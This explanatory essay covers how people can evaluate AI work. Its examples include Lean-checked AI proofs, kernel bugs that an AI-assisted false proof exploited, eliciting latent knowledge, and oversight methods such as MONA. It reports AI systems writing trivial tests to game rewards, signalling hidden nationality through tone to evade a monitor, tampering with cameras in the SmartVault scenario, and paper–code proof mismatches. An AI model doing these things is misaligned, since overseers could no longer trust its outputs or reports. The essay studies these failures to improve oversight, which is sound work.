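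Alpöge steered the work, but Claude supplied much of the mathematics, some of it in areas he hadn't mastered. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, reading that many pages would take about 21 years. When the communities certified the proof, it was therefore evaluable-only, meaning that people had excellent reason to think it was correct but nobody could explain it from beginning to end.

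### What Lean's kernel does

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* does this checking. A person or an AI system can find a proof by any method but must produce a derivation that spells out every step. The kernel accepts a step only if one of its fixed rules allows it, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. For example, if earlier steps establish A and "if A then B", the kernel confirms that the two As match and then allows B.

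An obfuscated argument doesn't work against Lean because the kernel checks every claim, so nobody has to know where an error might be. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes running a second, independently written checker on the 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations that Alpöge's results depend on. The recursive debate protocols would have rejected an argument this long, because any single error in it would be fatal.

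Until recently, few proofs were formalised because people had to write the formal versions themselves. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and came to 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained on his blog Xena how to interpret such proofs. His post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), lists four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI system wrote it. The communities then answered them for the Riemann proof:

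| Question | What could go wrong | Check on the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | The code proves some other theorem | Experts in Lean and number theory had read the statement |
| Does the code compile? | The proof contains errors or is incomplete | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | The code changes the meaning of a term | Two programs compared the proved theorem with the agreed statement |
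| Does it use a kernel bug? | The kernel accepts an invalid proof | Several other checkers, two of them with correctness proofs of their own, examined it |

Only the first question requires people to understand any mathematics. Buzzard illustrates that question with a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement looks right but is false, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would be worse, because a valid proof would be easy to find.

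The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its formal statement is short and older than the proof. Readers still need to know some of Lean's conventions. For instance, Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so the statement excludes the point 1, where the zeta function is actually undefined. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already reported, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, writing the statement for Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean users share, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could choose a version that suited their argument.

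Other statements are much harder to read. Buzzard found that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed over 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem, presumably because most careless mistakes would have made the theorem false. That is reasonable evidence against accidental mistakes, but much weaker evidence against a system deliberately choosing definitions that make the theorem easier to prove.

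The formal statement may also be missing. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard counted about 38 whose code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

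The second question is harder to answer than it sounds. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also put the code in a sandbox, because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles and could in theory delete his files.

Code can compile even if it relies on an unproved assumption added as an axiom. Rubinstein therefore scanned all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof for such additions and listed the axioms behind its main theorems. He found only Lean's three standard axioms.

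For the third question, the communities wrote a separate file stating the hypothesis using only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly this statement. Without that comparison, someone would have had to search 17 million lines for any redefinition of "zeta function" that made the hypothesis easier to prove.

### When the checkers accepted a false proof

The fourth question had become urgent in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you will always reach 1. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions. This made it possible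 to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows in Lean's logic.

A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also wrongly accepted the file, even though nanoda and Lean's kernel were written by different people in different programming languages. Nanoda examined the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developers had just fixed. The "disproof" exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

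Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, adds that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught such an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura is more hopeful. He concludes that a second checker makes cheating harder if people keep it up to date, because a false proof needed two separate bugs. Both can be right, since a second checker protects well against accidental bugs but less well against somebody who searches both programs for flaws.

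Lean's developers responded by adding checkers that come with proofs that they are correct. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes one, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. If ordinary set theory is consistent, con-leche's method cannot accept a proof of a false statement. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause a wrong answer, so the developers also made a version in Rust, called con-ron.

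This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. But for a false Riemann proof to get through, the official kernel would have to be wrong about the consistency proof, con-leche would have to wrongly accept the Riemann proof, and the other checkers would have to fail on it too. The communities also ran these checks on an exported list of proof steps that couldn't execute anything, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

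Breitner (2026), the main developer of Con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. An AI developer who rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof is therefore relying on the checkers to improve at least as fast as the model.

### Certifying one proof and reading another

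A result can also come with two different proofs, one for the kernel to check and one for people to read. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It came as both a paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two and found that they contained different arguments.

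They start with a simpler example. Suppose someone wants to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and writes that it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, since at x = 0 the first expression is 1 and the second is −1. The correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)², which does prove the claim. When a user asked ChatGPT to write the faulty argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted this proof, but the original argument was still wrong.

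In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma limits the size of a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean result uses m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code limit the effect of pressure with different inequalities, proved by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that anything in the paper is wrong, and these differences don't put the theorem in doubt, because the Lean code proves it separately. But a mathematician who reuses the paper's stronger lemma relies on a result that the kernel never checked.

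This happens because an AI system that translates a proof usually keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in that process rewards the system for preserving the original reasoning, and if the original contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, since someone then has to check that translation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. But that result concerns all possible texts, and they were able to compare these passages by hand, though slowly.

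A reader of the Navier–Stokes paper could follow every page, know that Lean had certified the theorem, and conclude that she understood the certified proof, when she had read a different one. Overseers face the same risk whenever a system supplies an action together with an explanation of it.

### A long human draft and a short counterexample

Readable proofs have their own problems. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, published a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had used no AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had studied it closely for months, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. About eight hours later, as Torres recounts, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of various AI models.

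These reports show that an expert can read an intelligible argument for months without noticing problems that AI critics raise within hours. Mathematicians may still be able to repair the draft using the same approach. If the AI critics had found nothing, readers would still have been unsure about the draft, whereas the kernel checked and accepted every step of Alpöge's proof.

Sometimes an AI system finds something that people can check without a kernel or a critic. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or squeezes space near each point. The conjecture said that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown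 that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

A reader can check a counterexample of this kind with two calculations. She works out the determinant and sees that all the variables cancel, leaving a constant. She then puts two different points into the map and gets the same result from both, so no map can recover the starting point. These calculations show her why the conjecture is false, so she understands the result even if she has no idea how anyone would have thought of those polynomials.

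### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

Many mathematicians were unhappy with the Riemann proof even though they accepted the certificate. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to understand why it was true and could explain it to others. Readers could then, at least in principle, check the proof themselves instead of taking it on trust. De Toffoli and Duede think the growing number of machine-written formal proofs should lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

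The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a milder view in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and says he doesn't know that they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

This kind of authority is unusual because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks, though most people never will. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale*, describes how a critic announced a potentially fatal flaw in the Riemann proof on the day it appeared, and accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers spread the claim. The experts' verdict didn't change, but people who couldn't read or run Lean had to decide whom to trust, just as they would have with an ordinary proof.

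In *We are materially and tactically in a bad position*, Chu (2026) goes further, arguing that Lean certificates alone can't be trusted and that the real test is extensive peer review. This fits the evidence poorly as a claim about correctness. Three papers from OpenAI's October release had to be withdrawn because of a sign error, and according to Buzzard none of them had Lean code. Conrad's careful reading of Masullo's draft was peer review too. Chu has a stronger point about understanding, since the profession has few ways to reward people for digesting proofs that other people or models have produced.

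Others think that mathematicians can know that a theorem is true long before they know why. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expected the Riemann proof to hold up and extracting its ideas to take years. Hales says he cares about how reliably mathematics supports science and civilisation, and a certificate serves that purpose well. Many published theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and mathematicians can now drop that condition without reading any of Alpöge's code.

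People who want to prove the next theorem also need the ideas. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports that mathematicians commonly feel that proofs were always a stand-in for their true goal, human understanding, and serve that purpose less well when machines can produce them without it. He proposes giving academic credit for explanations that show what motivates a result. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, made a related point about Navier–Stokes days before OpenAI's announcement. Engineers already simulate fluids successfully, so he thought the problem was valuable mainly for the new mathematics it might inspire, and he feared that an AI solution could spoil it for that purpose.

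Researchers currently have more incentive to certify proofs than to explain them. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that researchers had begun using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in an understandable form.

Mathematicians had a similar argument after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to a list of cases too long for people to go through, and had a computer check them. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof has to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can look over all of it. He thought accepting this one brought something like experiment into mathematics. He imagined Martian mathematicians who had such faith in a genius called Simon that they accepted "Simon says" as a proof. In his view,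 an appeal to a computer has the same form, and we accept it because we have better evidence that the computer is reliable than the Martians had for Simon.

Researchers later improved that evidence with a formal proof of the four-color theorem, which passed a proof checker in 2005, 29 years after the original proof. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* gives this delay as an example of how far formalisation used to trail research. People no longer had to trust Appel and Haken's programs, but they still couldn't survey the proof, so confidence in the theorem had grown without much gain in understanding.

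The Riemann proof began further from human understanding than Appel and Haken's proof, because they knew their overall strategy and left the tedious part to the machine. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how far people had "digested" them and put the Riemann proof last. A first look suggested only that it drew on large parts of modern number theory and geometry. The result he ranked first, on another set of fluid equations, had both a readable proof and a Lean version.

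Understanding may come faster this time. By November 22, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, though it depended on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed all six kernels Rubinstein ran on it. This suggests that humans could understand much of the original, but that it was too long to understand in the time available, as in Shlegeris's account of oversight.

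### What carries over to other AI actions

The mathematicians didn't have to trust Claude because, as in an interactive proof, the guarantee holds even if the prover is trying to deceive. The verifier here is a small fixed program, so flattery, persistence and a confident tone can't affect its result, as they could with the AI judges in the training experiments. Claude wrote con-leche, but con-leche checks proofs without using Claude.

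The Collatz episode shows that a fixed program can still have flaws, and that an AI system can help somebody find them. But once the developers repair a flaw, it stays repaired, and people can recheck old proofs. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. A company that discovered a weakness in its human reviewers would find it much harder to redo all their past reviews.

Some software can be verified the same way. Con-leche is one such program, because "this program never accepts a proof of a false statement" is a precise claim about code. In the pull-request example, the developers might ask for a proof that no user can read another user's files. Such a proof describes an idealised computer, so it wouldn't cover a fault in the compiler or the hardware. That gap led Lean's developers to build con-ron.

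Most actions have no formal statement to check. Nobody knows how to write down in Lean that an unusual data format will suit a company for the next ten years, or that a contract protects a client's interests. An AI system could propose a statement, but a person would still have to decide whether it captured what she wanted. That can be hard even in mathematics, as with the thousands of lines of definitions behind Axiom's theorem. With the Riemann hypothesis, people had to understand only a few lines to trust 17 million, but a full description of what people want from a piece of software could be as long as the software. The proof wouldn't cover any requirement the description left out, so a payment system proven never to lose a payment could still charge every customer twice.

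## Actions that no available procedure can evaluate

A tester could still discover the double charge by making a payment. For some actions, though, people have no test, critic or proof that would let them judge reliably. There are at least four reasons for this:

| Why evaluation fails | Example | What would make it possible |
|---|---|---|
| The system knows something that no test draws out | A security system has fooled its own camera | A way to get the system to report what it knows |
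| The consequences come too late | A data format that should pay off over ten years | Waiting, or forecasts with a good track record |
| People have no agreed standard | An AI editor's choice of the fairest headline | Agreement on what counts as fair |
| The only arguments for it are too delicate to check | A long argument that one false step would ruin | A sturdier argument for the same action |

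The reasons can overlap. The data format in the pull-request example involves both hidden knowledge and late consequences. In ten years the company will know how the format worked out, but by then it will have built everything else around it.

More information doesn't help when people disagree about the standard itself. Even two of the imaginary judges in Google DeepMind's target for amplified oversight might disagree about the headline, and then a real judge couldn't match both.

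### A diamond that may be gone

The best-known example of hidden knowledge is an imaginary building called the SmartVault. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an AI system that runs its machinery to protect a diamond from thieves:

1. A *predictor* takes the camera's footage and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People rate the predicted footage, and a model learns to imitate their ratings.
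3. The system searches for the actions whose predicted footage gets the best rating, and carries them out.

People can't follow most of these actions, so they judge them by the footage. The footage looks equally good whether the diamond is safe, a thief has replaced it with a convincing fake, or the actions included tampering with the camera. Judging by footage therefore gives the search no basis for favoring actions that keep the diamond safe.

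Christiano and colleagues think it would be sensible for the owners to install more cameras. But a more capable system might find a way around those too, and the researchers would rather not need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

The missing fact already seems to be in the predictor's calculations, because they must account for the tampering to predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond. The fact is also easy to understand. An owner who could ask whether the diamond was still on the pedestal, and get an honest no, would reject the plan without learning how the trick worked. Honest answers would therefore let people evaluate plans they don't understand. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a model to give such answers.

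### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious method is to add a second output, called the *reporter*, to the predictor and train it to answer questions. People can provide correct training answers only for situations they understand, such as ones where a clumsy AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to see. The developers hope that the reporter will also answer honestly when a more capable AI runs the vault.

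Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator would search those points for the diamond. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage to infer what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training label |
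|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| A thief visibly carries it off | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A fake fools the person labelling the video | Gone | Still there | Still there |
| A fake fools everyone after training | Gone | Still there | None |

If people label every training video correctly, both reporters get a perfect score, so the score does not favour the honest one, the direct translator. If people make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher. For example, if they mislabel 10 of 1,000 videos, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990. An owner who gets the human simulator learns only what she would have concluded from watching the footage herself.

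Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the model thinks, so they reject a method as soon as they can describe one realistic way for it to fail. They don't claim that training would necessarily produce the human simulator, and they find it plausible at first sight that translating is the most natural way to answer. A developer who needs only a method that usually works might accept some that they reject.

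### Why better evaluators may not be enough

One way to tell the two reporters apart is to label situations that would fool an ordinary observer. Suppose a trusted person runs the vault, tries to deceive people watching the footage, and then labels the video herself. If the camera has 100 software flaws that people could think of, she might exploit number 9 while the observers check numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates those observers would get this video wrong.

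However, a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws, would still answer correctly. It would fail only later, when the AI exploited some fact about transistors that no human knows.

In the next proposal, people use AI assistants to learn new science, then run the vault and label videos with their improved knowledge. For the sake of argument, Christiano and colleagues assume that debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling all work, so the assistants are honest and as helpful as they can be. They still see a gap, because ordinary training may need fewer resources to acquire knowledge than any process that people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. With the same resources, the people and their assistants would know less than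 the predictor, and a reporter could learn to simulate these better-informed people.

The debate theorems apply only to questions that a debate can reduce to human judgments. If the predictor has learned a fact that no feasible debate would bring out, that fact stays hidden even if every debater plays perfectly.

Developers could instead search directly for the model of the world that predicts best and teach people to use it. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a thief. People would then have excellent predictions but no way to connect them to what they care about. Christiano and colleagues call this *ontology mismatch*.

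"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK) leaves aside questions that are unclear even to someone who knows all the facts. In its example of an AI guarding a diamond, people might disagree about whether the diamond was still there if a jeweller cut it in two and left both pieces on the pedestal. A reporter, the component trained to answer questions using the model's knowledge, counts as a failure only if it gives a clearly wrong answer to an unambiguous question when the model had the information to answer correctly. Solving ELK in this narrow sense would therefore not help people evaluate actions for which they have no agreed standard.

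### Inaccessible information

Christiano described a broader version of the problem in 2020. He called information *accessible* if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. Everything else is *inaccessible*. For example, people can check a prediction of what a friend will say next, but not a claim about what she is thinking. A model may still need some representation of her thoughts to predict her words well.

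*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates this with a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts the planets' movements accurately for many days ahead. Anyone can check a prediction by looking at the sky. But if people wanted to know why the planets move as they do, they couldn't find out from accurate predictions alone, even if the network had learned something equivalent to the law of gravity.

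The definition also covers consequences that come too late. A model that learns to predict what happens over a day may also predict what happens over a year. If it does, the long-term prediction is accessible, but people who act on it before the year is over have to trust that the model generalises.

### A proof that feedback alone is not enough

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would either make significant progress on ELK or understand clearly why it was hard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) gives the most exact statement of the difficulty, in the form of a theorem.

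They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the system considers most probable. In one of their examples, a system reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks whether the sun was shining. The developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't reward the correct answer directly, but the system may still be able to infer it.

They first prove an encouraging result. If a system is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones, so rewarding correct answers doesn't penalise honesty. Two further results concern what happens when the evaluator can be wrong:

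- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that earns as much reward as possible will say what the evaluator believes. An honest system would lose reward on those questions.
- If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, training may still produce a system that says what the evaluator believes. This holds for any method that has no preference between equally capable systems.

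The second result shows that training may go wrong but not how often, which a developer willing to accept some risk would want to know. The proof also assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables, so it doesn't cover ontology mismatch. Relaxing that assumption would probably make honesty harder to achieve.

The theorem also shows that a solution would have to give developers a reason to prefer the honest system other than its behaviour in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest looking for one with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The detector that Wen and colleagues tried failed, which suggests that this won't be easy.

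Researchers can test such methods on models that withhold facts people already know. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored language models and compares their answers with reference facts taken from another model. The tests score both single replies and sets of ten, since an auditor can ask the same question repeatedly. Censored models provide a more natural test than models trained to keep an artificial secret. But the test still requires a list of the hidden facts, which the vault's owners don't have.

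### Plans that only seem evaluable

The vault's owners at least know that their camera might mislead them. People can also be wrong about whether they are able to judge something. A reader can feel certain that she would have noticed a problem in a plan, whether she can judge it correctly or only thinks she can.

Suppose an AI system proposes to build a laboratory, run a series of experiments, and use the results to design a new enzyme. A panel of biologists finds every step reasonable and approves the plan. But the most important choices come later and depend on results that nobody has yet. The panel has read a one-page account of a plan that branches on every possible result, and has approved whatever the system decides at each branch.

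The panel could trust the system to decide well, but it would need some reason to believe that the system isn't looking for plans that fool biologists. The panel's trust would then depend on what it knew about the system, and evaluating the plan would add little.

Studying the plan for months would help, since a reader who misses a trick the first time may catch it on a later reading. But it wouldn't guarantee that the reader catches it, as Conrad's months of reading Masullo's draft showed.

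A better reply is that people can measure how well they judge plans. Researchers can hide flaws in plans of the same type, or use plans whose results they already know, and count how many bad plans the reviewers approve. If reviewers catch all of 300 planted flaws, they probably miss fewer than 1 percent of similar flaws, because reviewers who missed 1 percent would catch all 300 only about 5 percent of the time. If reviewers miss many, they learn that their confidence was misplaced. An overseer could then accept only the types of plan that people have been shown to judge well.

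This reply works only for flaws that somebody can think of. The people planting flaws are like the vault's human operator, who could exploit any of the 100 weaknesses people might imagine but not the one that depended on unknown physics. The test can therefore prove that people can't judge a type of plan reliably, but if they pass, the result covers only flaws similar to the planted ones. A capable system might also recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

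Testing whether reviewers can judge long-term consequences is even harder. Researchers could ask them to judge decisions from ten years ago, but their AI assistant's training data may include the outcomes. Those decisions were also made by people, and an AI system's decisions may go wrong in other ways.

### Rewarding only steps that people can foresee

If people can't evaluate some plans, developers can try to train systems that don't produce them. Most oversight research tries to widen the range of strategies that people understand, but the method in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the system within the existing range.

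MONA stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to a high total of present and future rewards:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

A system can therefore learn to do something now that makes it easier to cheat later. MONA trains each action only on

r₁ + A₁,

where A₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

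Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, a Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. It then wrote a program that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.

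In the second experiment, a model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through the tone of its rewrite. One applicant earned $355 a year more than she spent. When the application described her as Welsh, the model praised her finances, and when it described her as English, the model warned that she had very little money to spare. The MONA-trained model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

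A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty seems to have made little difference. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still used tone instead. So the experiment shows that ordinary training can teach a model to pass hidden messages to itself, but it does not show that the monitor's penalty caused this.

The third experiment was a grid game. The system earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step, and the game ended when a camera detected a block going in. The system could push in both blocks and score twice if it first placed one in front of the camera. If future points count in full, this raises the total score whenever it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Systems that looked far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA-trained one didn't.

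MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based the approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from each rewritten application. The model soon learned to signal nationality to this copy without the monitor detecting it, again through tone.

The method can prevent a system from learning good strategies as well as bad ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible for a MONA-trained system to learn such a move, since nobody would have approved it in advance. AlphaGo's developers could safely reward moves they didn't understand because Go has a perfect measure of success. With an imperfect measure, an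 overseer can't tell whether an action they don't understand is good or harmful.

MONA also doesn't stop cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The system can still earn reward by making each step look better than it is. Developers therefore need steps small enough to evaluate accurately, and MONA doesn't provide a way to identify them. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it as preparation for more capable ones.

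### Becoming more cautious after losses

Another response lets a system act on its own judgment but makes it more cautious whenever something goes wrong. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, assume that the system always has a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or asking a person. Several weaker overseers score each possible action, and the system picks the action with the highest value of

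U − λΔ.

U is the system's estimate of the action's usefulness, and Δ is the total difference between the overseers' scores for the action and their scores for the fallback. The number λ sets the level of caution. If λ is high enough, the system always chooses the fallback.

The method adjusts λ after every action. If the developers will tolerate harm in 5 percent of cases, then with the settings from the main experiment, λ rises by 0.285 after a harmful action and falls by 0.015 after a harmless one. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel the effect of one harmful action, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near 5 percent. Overman and Bayati prove that this rate can't stay above the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

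The researchers tested this on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each problem, and in about half the cases the most thorough one contained a security hole that the researchers had told the agent to plant. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each solution, and each copy saw only four other files from the project.

| Rule for choosing a solution | Solutions with a planted hole | Problems solved |
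|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept harm close to the 5 percent target but gave up most of the benefit of the thorough solutions. Better overseers would presumably improve this trade-off, because the system could then reject the harmful solutions while rejecting fewer good ones.

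More basically, the method depends on somebody finding out afterwards whether each action did harm. The researchers knew because they had planted the holes themselves. In practice, an undiscovered hole would count as harmless, and λ would fall. If nobody can evaluate the actions even in hindsight, the method could therefore become less cautious while the harm continued.

The guarantee also weakens when people discover harm late. If they learn of each harm up to 1,000 decisions later, the bound on the harm rate after 10,000 decisions rises by 10 percentage points. Overman and Bayati add that the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average and learns only from harm that has already happened.

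### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes the necessary knowledge exists, but no single person has enough of it. A patient's symptoms might point to any of several diseases from different branches of medicine. A cardiologist may be unable to name the disease but still able to rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgments, without anyone knowing the right answers.

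For example, each patient might have five possible diagnoses, one of them correct. For each patient, an expert rules out one of the four wrong diagnoses, each equally likely to be chosen. The expert never rules out the AI system's answer when it is right, and rules it out a quarter of the time when it is wrong. So if experts rule out the system's answer for 50 of 1,000 patients, the system was probably wrong for about 4 × 50 = 200 patients, and its accuracy is about 80 percent.

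This requires less expertise but more labels. In the example, researchers would need nearly five times as many of these judgments as ordinary correct answers to get an equally precise estimate. The paper also combines the two kinds of label and uses the partial judgments to improve an AI system automatically.

The estimate describes the system's average accuracy. If experts ruled out 50 of the diagnoses, the doctors know those are wrong, but not which 150 or so of the other 950 are also wrong. The simple calculation overstates the system's accuracy if experts mostly rule out far-fetched diagnoses that the system would never suggest, because they will then rarely contradict it. The method also needs a list of answers that includes the right one, and experts who together know enough to exclude the others. It combines what different people know, so it can't supply information that only the AI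 system has.

### Relying on generalisation from easy tasks

Developers can also train a model on tasks that people can judge and hope that its good behaviour carries over to tasks they can't. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this called *weak-to-strong generalization*. They trained strong models on answers from weaker models, which stood in for human supervisors, and the strong models became more accurate than the weaker ones. Apparently the strong models already had much of the necessary ability, and the imperfect answers were enough to bring it out.

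Burns and colleagues could measure whether a strong model improved on its teacher because they had the correct answers. A model that improves on its teacher's answers must sometimes disagree with the teacher. In practice, a supervisor without the correct answers wouldn't know whether a model that disagreed with her had corrected her mistake or made one of its own.

Friedl and colleagues imagine a model trained to say whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who gets every training example right. The model could fit these examples equally well by learning to say whether the code is correct or by learning to say whether the engineer would think so. The two rules give different answers only on code with flaws too subtle for her to notice, which is where she needs the model's help. Training may well produce the first rule, but perfect labels can't guarantee it. As of 2026,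 Friedl and colleagues list experiments on whether honesty generalises from easy questions to hard ones among the work still to be done.

This is the only one of the four responses that would let people use knowledge that they and their overseers lack, without waiting to see the results. However, it leaves them no way to check an individual answer. If the vault's owners relied on it and it failed, they would keep being told that the diamond was there even if it was gone.

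## How much trust a passed evaluation supports

How far to trust an action that passed an evaluation depends partly on how many bad actions the system proposes in the first place. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1,000 are bad, and the procedure passes 95 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones. Then 8,550 good actions and 50 bad ones pass, so about 0.6 percent of the passed actions are bad. In general, the share is

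bf / (bf + (1 − b)t),

where b is the share of proposals that are bad, f is the share of bad proposals that pass, and t is the share of good ones that pass.

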